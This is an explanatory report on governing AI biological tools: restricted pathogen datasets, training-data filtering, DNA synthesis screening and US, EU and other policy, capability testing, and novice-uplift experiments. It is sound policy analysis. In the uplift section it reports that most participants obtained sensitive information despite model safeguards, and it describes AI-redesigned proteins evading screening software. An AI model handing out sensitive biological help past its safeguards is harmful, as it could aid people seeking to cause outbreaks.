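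Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policies for asking scientists what they could "reasonably" anticipate from an experiment, because people answer that question differently. But their own definitions rely on the same test, since they cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain properties. They acknowledge that the board would have to replace this language with objective criteria. Until someone writes those criteria, it is hard to know whether the system would be more predictable than the policies it is meant to improve on.

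The proposal is also vague about what would move a type of data from one level to another. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend experiments comparing models trained with and without particular datasets. The board could use the results to decide when to loosen controls. If a model trained on a restricted dataset did no better on worrying tasks than one trained without it, the board would have a good reason to release the dataset.

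### The comparison with medical records

Scientists already accept restrictions on human health and genome data, and supporters of the levels want to extend that practice to pathogens. The National Academies committee describes two American systems run by NIH, one of which is an archive called dbGaP. Scientists who want its data must justify each request to a committee of federal employees. Decisions can take months and are difficult to appeal, so Bloomfield and colleagues insist on deadlines and appeals in their own scheme.

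The second system, the All of Us Research Program, mainly checks the user. The user's institution signs an agreement taking responsibility, and the user completes training, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. The user can then analyse the data in an online workspace but can't take individual records out of it. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed up. England's OpenSAFELY platform is stricter, since researchers submit code to run on patients' records and never see the records. These systems show that many scientists can do useful work on data they don't possess.

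A leaked medical record mainly hurts the person it describes, and a larger leak hurts more people. A leaked pathogen dataset might hurt nobody, since few thieves could use it, but in the worst case it could contribute to a pandemic. An error rate that is tolerable for medical records could therefore be far too high for level 4 data. But far fewer people need level 4 data, so a host could check each of them more thoroughly.

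An archive can partly protect privacy by stripping names from health records while keeping most of their scientific value. It can't remove the dangerous information from pathogen data in the same way, because the link between a genetic change and a dangerous trait is often what researchers need to study.

Health researchers usually want to take away averages and trends, which a reviewer can check quickly, but AI developers want a trained model, which retains some of what it learned from the data. All of Us doesn't let researchers use its data to train outside models, and a model built in its workspace has to stay there. The National Academies committee therefore doubts that the programme is a suitable example for AI training data, but considers it a good case study of how to contain the data, the tool and the users in one place. A vaccine group working with level 3 data could face the same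 limits and be unable to publish its model in the way its colleagues and journals expect.

Secure platforms could also make research easier. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) says American biological data are scattered across systems that don't work well together, and proposes managed access as part of the solution. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra argues for ambitious projects to generate the data that medicine needs, with the datasets most relevant to misuse reserved for legitimate scientists.

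Training large models in a secure environment takes specialised computers, which someone would have to pay for. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. Academic promotion is another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic who sits on promotion committees, warns that these committees took years to value open-source software and mostly won't give similar credit for a managed release. The warning is about AI tools, but a young virologist with a restricted dataset could have the same problem.

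### What developers have left out of training

Some developers have restricted data voluntarily. The Evo 2 team removed viruses that infect humans and other organisms with complex cells from its DNA model's training data. EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, left a large set of viral proteins out of the open version of its ESM3 model. Both models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. Pannu, who took part in the Evo 2 work, said that model's performance on them was effectively random. The evidence from ESM3 is stronger in one respect, because EvolutionaryScale could compare versions it had trained with and without the data.

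In October 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere published a more systematic test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026). They trained protein models of several sizes, some with viral data and some without. Leaving out the viral data made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins, especially the larger models, but had little effect on predictions about other proteins. On one test, increasing the size of the models trained without viral data produced only 36% of the normal improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins.

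However, Maiwald and colleagues found that a model could regain almost all of the lost performance if someone supplied the missing data afterwards. Voluntary exclusion is therefore a weak safeguard for an open-weight model when the excluded data are public, as most of the relevant data for protein models are. It still has some value, because the version most people download is less capable in the areas of concern.

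This result also supports controlling data at the source. If supplying the missing data can restore an ability, restricting that data should make the ability harder to restore. Maiwald and colleagues also found that their models learned little about an excluded family of viruses from data on other families. They suggest that data levels could therefore have a targeted effect, with little harm to work on other proteins.

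There are reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Much of the measured effect came from a single family of viruses, and on one test the researchers couldn't be confident that performance had fallen for any other family. They studied one type of model and measured how well it made predictions, which doesn't directly measure its ability to cause harm. Chan and colleagues also cite tests in which ESM3 could produce some hazardous proteins despite the exclusions. Two of the researchers behind the October study, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped write the data-level proposal. That makes their unwelcome finding about voluntary exclusion more persuasive, but other groups need to confirm their encouraging one.

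The National Academies committee had raised a different problem in 2025, arguing that developers can't identify in advance which data points will lead to a risky prediction, so they would have to exclude large amounts of data and lose useful abilities too. The October study suggests that a broad exclusion does little harm to the work of biologists who don't study viruses, but it would still hinder those who do. A model that performs poorly on viruses is less useful for designing vaccines or gene therapies, which is why the data-level proposal would give approved researchers access to the restricted data instead of excluding it from all training.

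### Whether the public data are already enough

The most damaging objection is that models may not need the restricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues would not restrict existing data, and they acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences how well a virus will function, without additional experimental results. If future models can learn from abundant public sequences what they would have learned from the restricted data, the controls will burden virologists and provide very little protection. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise their framework.

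Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, argue that large collections of genomes could contribute to advanced capabilities even if no biosecurity rule covers the organisms they come from. A system that classifies each dataset separately could miss what a model learns from thousands of them together.

Supporters of restrictions can reply that functional data on dangerous viruses are still scarce, and that even a temporary delay is valuable. The reply is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about how AI will develop. Researchers have only begun to test that assumption by training the same model on different kinds of data.

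### Outbreaks and fast sharing

Restrictions could be most harmful at the start of an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when that condition applies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines the early months of 2020. A Chinese researcher shared the first genome openly on 10 January, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, scientists were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine companies used the results to choose their candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Many of those results might have fallen into level 3 or 4. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions while the scale of the threat was still unclear.

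The exception may also be too narrow. Pannu herself notes that vaccine designers knew which viral protein to target because of earlier research on a related coronavirus. An exception for the pathogen causing the outbreak might not cover data on related pathogens, which could be just as useful in the first week.

One solution would be to approve outbreak researchers in advance, so that they already had access to the restricted data when an emergency began. Another would be to lift restrictions automatically when a health agency raised an alert, and let the panel object afterwards. The second is faster, but the panel couldn't withdraw data that had already spread. Either would also have to fit with pathogen sharing under the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

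### When other countries publish

A restriction in one country achieves little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes similar data. Bloomfield and colleagues say their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Pannu is hopeful about this because a pandemic virus makes a poor weapon for a state, which would struggle to protect its own people from it. She thinks China and the United States have an equal interest in preventing a pandemic.

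Governments that all want to prevent pandemics may still disagree about restricting data. They also want strong biotechnology industries, and each might suspect the others of restricting publication while using the data themselves. Trump and colleagues warn that when datasets are proprietary or under state control, outsiders can't easily judge what a model trained on them could do. Data controls could make this uncertainty worse unless countries allow some outside inspection.

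Still, data controls have an advantage over model controls because they need to cover fewer groups. If only a few dozen laboratories produce the most sensitive data, an agreement among the countries that host them could cover most of the problem, whereas groups almost anywhere can train a small model. Until somebody publishes the results, a partial agreement would also restrict data more effectively than model weights, because a laboratory outside it would have to repeat expensive experiments to get the data but could get the weights by copying a file.

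### Whether labels would help an attacker

Thieves can use a level 4 label to identify datasets worth stealing, and collecting those datasets on one secure platform gives them a single target. Aveggio and colleagues describe a similar problem with detailed tests of biological AI tools, which could act as a "blueprint" by showing which tools are best for causing harm.

The broad categories probably reveal little, since governments have published lists of worrying research outcomes for decades. Scientists need precise rules to classify their work consistently, but the more precisely the board describes the data it considers dangerous, the more it tells an attacker. Aveggio and colleagues propose publishing general results about tools and restricting the sensitive ones to vetted people. The board could similarly publish its general criteria and keep its catalogue of specific datasets private,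 though a scientist who disputed a classification would then need access to the reasons for it.

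## The case for leaving design tools open and screening DNA orders

A biological design can't make anyone ill while it is only a computer file. Some scientists therefore want to leave design tools open and put the main check at the point where somebody turns a design into DNA. Vetting users and restricting data do little about models people have already downloaded, but someone with a copied model still needs DNA and will usually have to buy it from a company that can refuse to make it.

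### Why leave the software open

The main argument for open tools is that they speed up medical research. A laboratory that can download a protein-design model can adapt it to a neglected disease without asking permission. Restrictions on software slow this work even when it does not involve pathogens, whereas screening DNA orders causes little delay unless an order looks risky. Screening also requires little of AI developers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, and gives this as one reason Washington and Beijing could both accept screening.

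A rule on software also has to anticipate what a model's designs might do, even though many of them never work. A DNA supplier has an easier task, because it is assessing a particular customer's order for a particular sequence.

The idea is older than the current AI tools. In 2006, a US government advisory board recommended focusing policy on synthetic DNA orders, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The paper also cites work by the philanthropy Sentinel Bio, which looked at more than 200 other physical chokepoints and then decided to put more effort into this one.

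Protein designers took a similar position in March 2024, when more than 90 of them signed the Responsible AI x Biodesign community commitments. The signatories believed that the benefits of current AI tools for protein design far outweighed the potential for harm. They promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow industry-standard screening practices, and to support better ways of detecting hazardous sequences before anyone makes them. They didn't promise to keep their models private. The commitments are voluntary, so they mostly bind people who already intended to act responsibly, but they gave suppliers that screen orders a commercial advantage with some of the field's leading laboratories.

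David Baker, who later won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins, was one of the signatories. Two months before signing, he and the geneticist George Church had proposed in *Science* that DNA makers should also log every sequence they produce, in records that investigators would consult only in an emergency.

Few supporters of screening think it is enough by itself. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that screening be improved and that the US government evaluate the most advanced biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative campaigns for compulsory screening and also published the tiered access framework by Carter and Butchello. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have called for a screening law, while their companies restrict who can use their strongest models for biology. Most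 of the disagreement is about whether good screening would make it safe to leave the riskiest tools open.

### How a supplier checks an order

Suppose a university laboratory designs a new vaccine protein and sends the DNA sequence to a supplier. The supplier's software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the closest match comes from a harmful pathogen, experts at the company review the order, according to IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*. Many of these matches turn out to be harmless, partly because dangerous organisms share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives.

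The supplier also checks the customer, to confirm that the laboratory exists, that the person placing the order works there, and that neither has given cause for suspicion. A match with a viral protein is expected in an order from a vaccine group but would be odd in one from a company that makes detergents.

If the sequence or the customer raises a concern, the supplier asks what the DNA is for and who is supervising the work. It can then make the DNA, wait for more evidence or refuse. It keeps a record of the order and its decision, which may help investigators even if the decision was wrong.

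Suppliers were doing much of this before governments asked them to. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s, and the first US government guidance followed in 2010. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to a common protocol. This makes it harder for a customer refused by one company to find another with lower standards.

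The original guidance focused on regulated organisms and toxins. A later version from the US health department, HHS (2023), recommends gradually extending screening to all sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. This goal is better but harder to meet. A company can look up whether an organism is on a list, but judging what a stretch of DNA contributes to disease takes biological knowledge that often doesn't exist.

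Screening costs money and sometimes loses a sale. A competitor that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster, and may win orders that a careful company would have questioned. The consortium can set rules for its members but has no power over companies that never join. Gammack, a supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the government should regulate his industry.

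### An international standard with room for interpretation

In March 2024, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies, published ISO 20688-2:2024, a standard for companies that make gene fragments, genes and genomes. Much of it deals with production and quality control, but it also requires suppliers to screen orders and customers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) calls it the first globally negotiated technical standard to include such requirements. No country has to adopt it, and suppliers can ignore it unless a law, funder or customer requires them to follow it.

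The standard also leaves much for others to decide, especially which sequences count as concerning. Zakaria and colleagues report that suppliers and regulators use different lists, minimum sequence lengths and rules for referring a doubtful order to an expert. Two companies could therefore both follow the standard and reach different decisions about the same order.

Mehta and Hopkins warn that without validated ways to measure how well a company's screening software works, screening rules could become paperwork with little security value. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has spent several years developing such standards and tests, and they think the results are good enough to support broader legal requirements.

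The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), the non-profit that manages access to Microsoft's sensitive study data, offers suppliers a free, open-source screening program called the Common Mechanism. A small supplier can run it without building a database or buying a commercial service. Experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America helped develop it, and IBBIS hosts it in Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system.

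The supplier still has to employ someone who can interpret the results and deal with the customer. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which describes the Common Mechanism, acknowledges that suppliers need further incentives to adopt and improve screening, particularly outside the United States. Free software lowers the cost of screening, but a company still spends less if it doesn't screen at all.

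IBBIS also runs the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which is trying to agree on definitions and minimum expectations. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium is working on a common definition of a "sequence of concern". Participation in both is voluntary. If they succeed, suppliers in Nairobi and Boston could apply the same definition, and a regulator could compare their results.

Zakaria and colleagues worry that if new standards require the most advanced methods from the start, suppliers that have never screened may decide not to screen at all. They propose that these companies start with a basic sequence check, a simple customer check, records and a named person responsible for biosecurity, and add more demanding methods later. The drawback is that an attacker can look for companies that have only just started. But many of these companies currently do nothing, so even a basic check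 would be an improvement.

### What the Microsoft study tested

The Microsoft study examined how far AI protein-design tools had undermined screening that compares DNA orders with known sequences, and whether screening companies could fix the problem. It was published in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

The whole study took place on computers. The researchers started with 72 proteins of concern, used AI to generate more than 70,000 altered versions, and checked whether the screening programs would flag them. The programs missed many of the versions that looked likely to keep their original function. Screening companies repaired the programs before publication, and the repaired programs caught on average about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work.

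The study didn't show that anyone could have used these designs to cause harm, a point also made in Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. Nobody made the proteins, so "likely to work" was a software prediction. The missed 3% might include some working toxins, or none. The study also tested only the sequence check, while a real supplier would check the customer too.

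Supporters of open tools can fairly call this a success. Researchers found the gap using design software that was already available, and companies fixed it without anyone having to withdraw a model. If only a few vetted users had been able to run such software, defenders might have taken longer to find the problem.

But the gap remained until someone looked for it, and nobody knows whether an attacker would have found it first. The repair was also designed for the tools of its time. Zakaria and colleagues cite later tests under harder conditions, in which some of the updated programs recognised AI-redesigned material better than others. Someone will have to keep testing screening programs against new design tools, pay for the updates and make sure suppliers install them. Commercial screening companies have a reason to do this if customers can tell good software from bad, which is another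 argument for independent tests.

### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* is the fullest analysis of its terms so far.

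To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with a screening system that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers largely certified their own compliance. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of concerning sequences and the method for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to evade their checks.

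Independent testing is the most important change, because a company can believe that its screening works and be wrong, as the Microsoft study showed. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary checks to verified ones real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), which summarizes coverage by *Science*.

#### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

Some laboratories make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that prints short strands on demand. No supplier sees what they print, so checks on commercial orders don't cover it. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new policy also controls their use by requiring a machine to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A machine may do limited work without a connection to the screener under conditions that NIST has verified.

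This requirement applies to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it. Published model weights pose the same problem, although a government willing to pay could at least find and replace old machines.

#### Reports and penalties

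The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Under the new policy, verified screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. NIST is to standardise the deadlines and procedures. These reports would let the authorities see flagged orders from different suppliers together, which no single company can do. They could also include many harmless matches, so the system's value will depend on how well the screeners filter those out.

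The penalties resemble those in the July policy on high-risk research, including up to five years without federal funding, consequences for the whole institution if one researcher breaks the rules, and possible liability under the False Claims Act. Universities will probably respond by no longer letting individual scientists choose their suppliers. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of extra work for university biosafety staff.

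#### A start date in October 2027

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and applies in full from October 2027. It came 15 months after the deadline set by a May 2025 executive order, which had given officials 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework.

According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the old framework would have required screening of sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from April 2025 and lowered the threshold to 50 in October 2026. Because of the delay, federally funded laboratories will get the stricter threshold about a year later than planned, though with independent tests to support it.

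NIST may not meet the new schedule. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy says the agency has a lot to do in a short time without certain funding. If NIST can't verify enough screeners by October 2027, laboratories may have too few certified suppliers. The government would then have to postpone the requirement or accept weaker evidence that a screener works.

#### Buyers outside the policy

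The policy doesn't bind people and organisations that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The policy encourages suppliers to apply it to all orders but can't require them to. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may screen everyone, since running two systems is awkward, but a supplier whose customers all lack federal funding has little reason to bear the cost of screening.

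The people most likely to cause deliberate harm presumably don't apply for federal grants, so the policy protects against them mostly through its effect on suppliers. Esvelt hopes that companies will extend the checks to all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone to get what they need. If most large suppliers do so, the policy's formal limit will matter less. But a future administration could revise the policy, as this one revised its predecessor's.

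### Attempts to cover every buyer

Only Congress can close this gap across the United States. In an open letter published on 3 June 2026, scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Baker, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported. They called screening one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available, and wanted Congress to act in the current session.

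AI companies have an interest in this argument, because a screening law would put the legal duties on another industry. But the suppliers who would bear those duties have also asked for a law, and several IGSC members signed the letter. They want their competitors to face the same costs.

Members of Congress have introduced three main bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules for suppliers, including checks on orders and customers | Introduced in January 2026 by Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat |
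| H.R. 10197 | Improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis in domestic and foreign commerce | Introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to a House committee |
| H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Support NIST's work on screening standards | Passed by the House in July 2026 |

H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest, but it would support the development of standards without settling who must follow them. Mehta and Hopkins describe S. 3741 as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes a commercial case for such a requirement, arguing that companies that meet the standard would gain an advantage and those that refuse would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

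The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine them. The combined law would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines that sells to American or foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue its rules and would review them every two years, and NIST would test screeners against AI-designed sequences. The organisation is aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then must be reintroduced.

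A law could also favour the largest suppliers, which can spread the cost of compliance over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins think a competitive market in outside screening services would reduce this problem, because small suppliers could buy the service instead of developing their own. Legislators in California and New York have also proposed state requirements. Gammack welcomes California's effort but would prefer a national law, because suppliers would find differing state rules hard to follow and customers could order from elsewhere.

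### Britain, the European Union and New Zealand

The broadest proposed rules are in the European Commission's draft Biotech Act, published in December 2025. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU to screen orders, regardless of who funds the customer. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027, and suppliers would probably need time to comply after that.

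Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024 on checking sequences and customers, dealing with suspicious orders and screening the use of benchtop machines. British funders could make compliance a condition of their grants, as American agencies have done, but the guidance itself does not tie funding to compliance.

New Zealand's government included screening requirements in its Gene Technology Bill, which would make it an offence for suppliers not to comply with them. By March 2026 the bill had stalled because the governing parties disagreed about its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Screening was not the controversial part and might have passed more easily in a separate bill.

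These gaps matter to every country because suppliers ship across borders. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count, but no national screening policy. Some of its largest companies, including BGI, have still joined the IGSC and say they follow its protocol. Foreign suppliers will also have to meet the new US purchasing conditions if they want to sell to federally funded American customers.

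### Whether screening is strong enough to justify open tools

IBBIS has identified more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide and found public evidence of screening at only 69. The true number is probably higher, since some companies may screen without advertising it. The largest suppliers are also more likely to screen, so well over a tenth of orders are probably screened, but someone trying to avoid screening needs only one supplier that doesn't do it. Researchers IBBIS interviewed in 15 African countries reported little or no screening by their suppliers, mostly because few of those countries have clear rules.

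IGSC membership doesn't guarantee effective screening either. Zakaria and colleagues describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered material that should have raised concerns. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. This weakens the case for relying on screening more than the Microsoft result does, because the orders were real and the customer checks failed too. The test predates the US policy, under which NIST is supposed to find such failures before an attacker does.

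Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, aims for more than 80% of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to correctly identify concerning sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to still be able to get DNA cheaply and easily. These goals are ambitious given where the industry is now, and reaching them would still leave up to a fifth of suppliers without full screening.

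In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) accept that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself because of recent advances in laboratory techniques, and that AI agents may defeat many current procedures unless companies update them. They are optimistic about better software, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped being effective. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines. Sentinel, the funder, is also starting a programme on other physical control points, such as automated laboratories and companies that run experiments for clients.

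Gronvall makes the more basic objection that researchers can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA. She supports screening as one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

Screening DNA orders is still worthwhile despite these problems. It works against people whether or not they use a design tool, and whichever tool they use. It burdens few honest researchers, and most of its current failures come from companies that screen poorly or not at all. Governments can fix much of that with laws and tests.

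The case for leaving every design tool open is weaker, because it depends on screening to catch dangerous orders from users of the most capable tools. Those tools are the most likely to produce working sequences that resemble nothing in a supplier's database, so screening becomes less reliable as they improve, unless it improves at least as quickly. This hardly matters for an ordinary protein-structure predictor, so keeping one open is easy to defend. But if a tool can design new, functional viral sequences and a supplier fails to catch an order for one, there may be no other check before someone has the material.

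## The case for restricting only what tests show to be dangerous

Vetting users, restricting data and screening DNA orders all burden scientists because of what AI tools might be able to do. Supporters of an "if-then" rule would instead name a worrying capability in advance, test tools for it, and restrict only those that showed it. Most tools would never show it and so would stay open.

### From a named capability to a restriction

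Some of the researchers who later proposed the data levels made an early case for this approach in *Science*. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) asked governments to require tests of a narrow class of advanced biological models before release, whether companies or universities developed them. In the United States, a federal agency would arrange an independent evaluation and could impose safety measures, such as limiting the model to API access. Officials would apply "a presumption toward openness" in their decisions.

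A model would need testing if its developer used a very large amount of computing, for example more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to train it on very large amounts of biological data. A smaller model would also need testing if it was trained on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new results linking a virus's genes to its ability to spread. Other models would not need it. Bloomfield and colleagues thought that trying to control a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good.

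Evaluators would ask whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or better at evading immunity and medicines. Making the pathogen to find out could start an outbreak, so the paper suggests proxy tests, which measure a similar ability on something harmless. For example, evaluators could check whether an AI-run robotic laboratory can make a benign pathogen without human help. They would set the threshold beforehand, perhaps as the percentage of steps the AI automated. In 2024 Bloomfield and colleagues expected existing models to pass such tests.

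The National Academies committee recommended a similar strategy in 2025 but wanted evaluators to start by monitoring new datasets. A capable model needs good training data, which take a long time to collect, so a new dataset gives early warning. If someone published clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, evaluators would begin checking whether models could predict or design that trait. If a model could reliably generate a new virus that can replicate, they would assess the risk of someone using it to develop a weapon.

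Under the committee's strategy, crossing a threshold leads to a risk assessment, which may lead to a restriction. The assessors would consider how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what skills and resources an attacker would need, and how far society could limit the damage. A capability that only a large state laboratory could exploit might therefore lead to a different response from one that an amateur could use.

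Supporters argue that science and medicine would benefit from delaying restrictions until tests show danger. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a University of Virginia blog post, warns that restrictions based on speculation could slow the development of vaccines and other countermeasures. Tying restrictions to observable warning signs would let that work continue under monitoring.

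Anthropic followed something like an if-then rule when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked because of its test results. Specialised biological tools have no equally established tests. In December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) urged the US AI Safety Institute to develop a standard set of tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for checking whether safeguards work, and software for detecting highly sensitive data in training sets.

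### Novices with a computer

Two experiments published in February 2026 measured uplift directly, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on hard problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tests. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading AI models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

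Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, either with AI or without.

AI raised novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) with and without AI. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance.

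The novices with AI did better on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was a virology design task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model find and explain the literature. On three of the four test sets with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have scored higher with more time.

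The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some participants may have rejected good advice, since most tried to verify what the models told them but lacked the knowledge to do it well. If so, the experiment underestimates what a more skilful user could get from the same models.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure counts everyone whose written responses gave no sign of difficulty, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the safeguards would stop an attacker.

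The study shows that someone without training in biology could use AI to solve some problems that used to require a specialist. It can't show whether that person could carry out the work, because every task took place on a computer. It also didn't recreate an attacker's motivation, because most of the people doing written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for right answers. The main models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, date from mid-2025 or earlier.

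### Novices in a laboratory

The laboratory experiment found much less uplift. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers did not limit the help they gave.

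The participants attempted five tasks, from using a pipette accurately to producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Three together modelled the central steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The participants received only safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

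Only nine people completed all three central tasks, four with AI and five without. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and subject experts and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher rates in a companion study.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
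| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the four main tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

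Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even slightly reduced novices' chances of success, but an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for those models and users.

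The participants' chat records suggest why the results differed between tasks. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was about equally likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. Four in ten AI users never uploaded a photograph to a model, and heavier use did not predict success at growing cells.

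The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It could underestimate the danger, because a determined attacker could take longer, recruit help or already have some training. It could also overestimate the danger, because participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and they never had to join the separate tasks into one project.

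The trial was also too small to detect an effect reliably when success rates were so low. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the three central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

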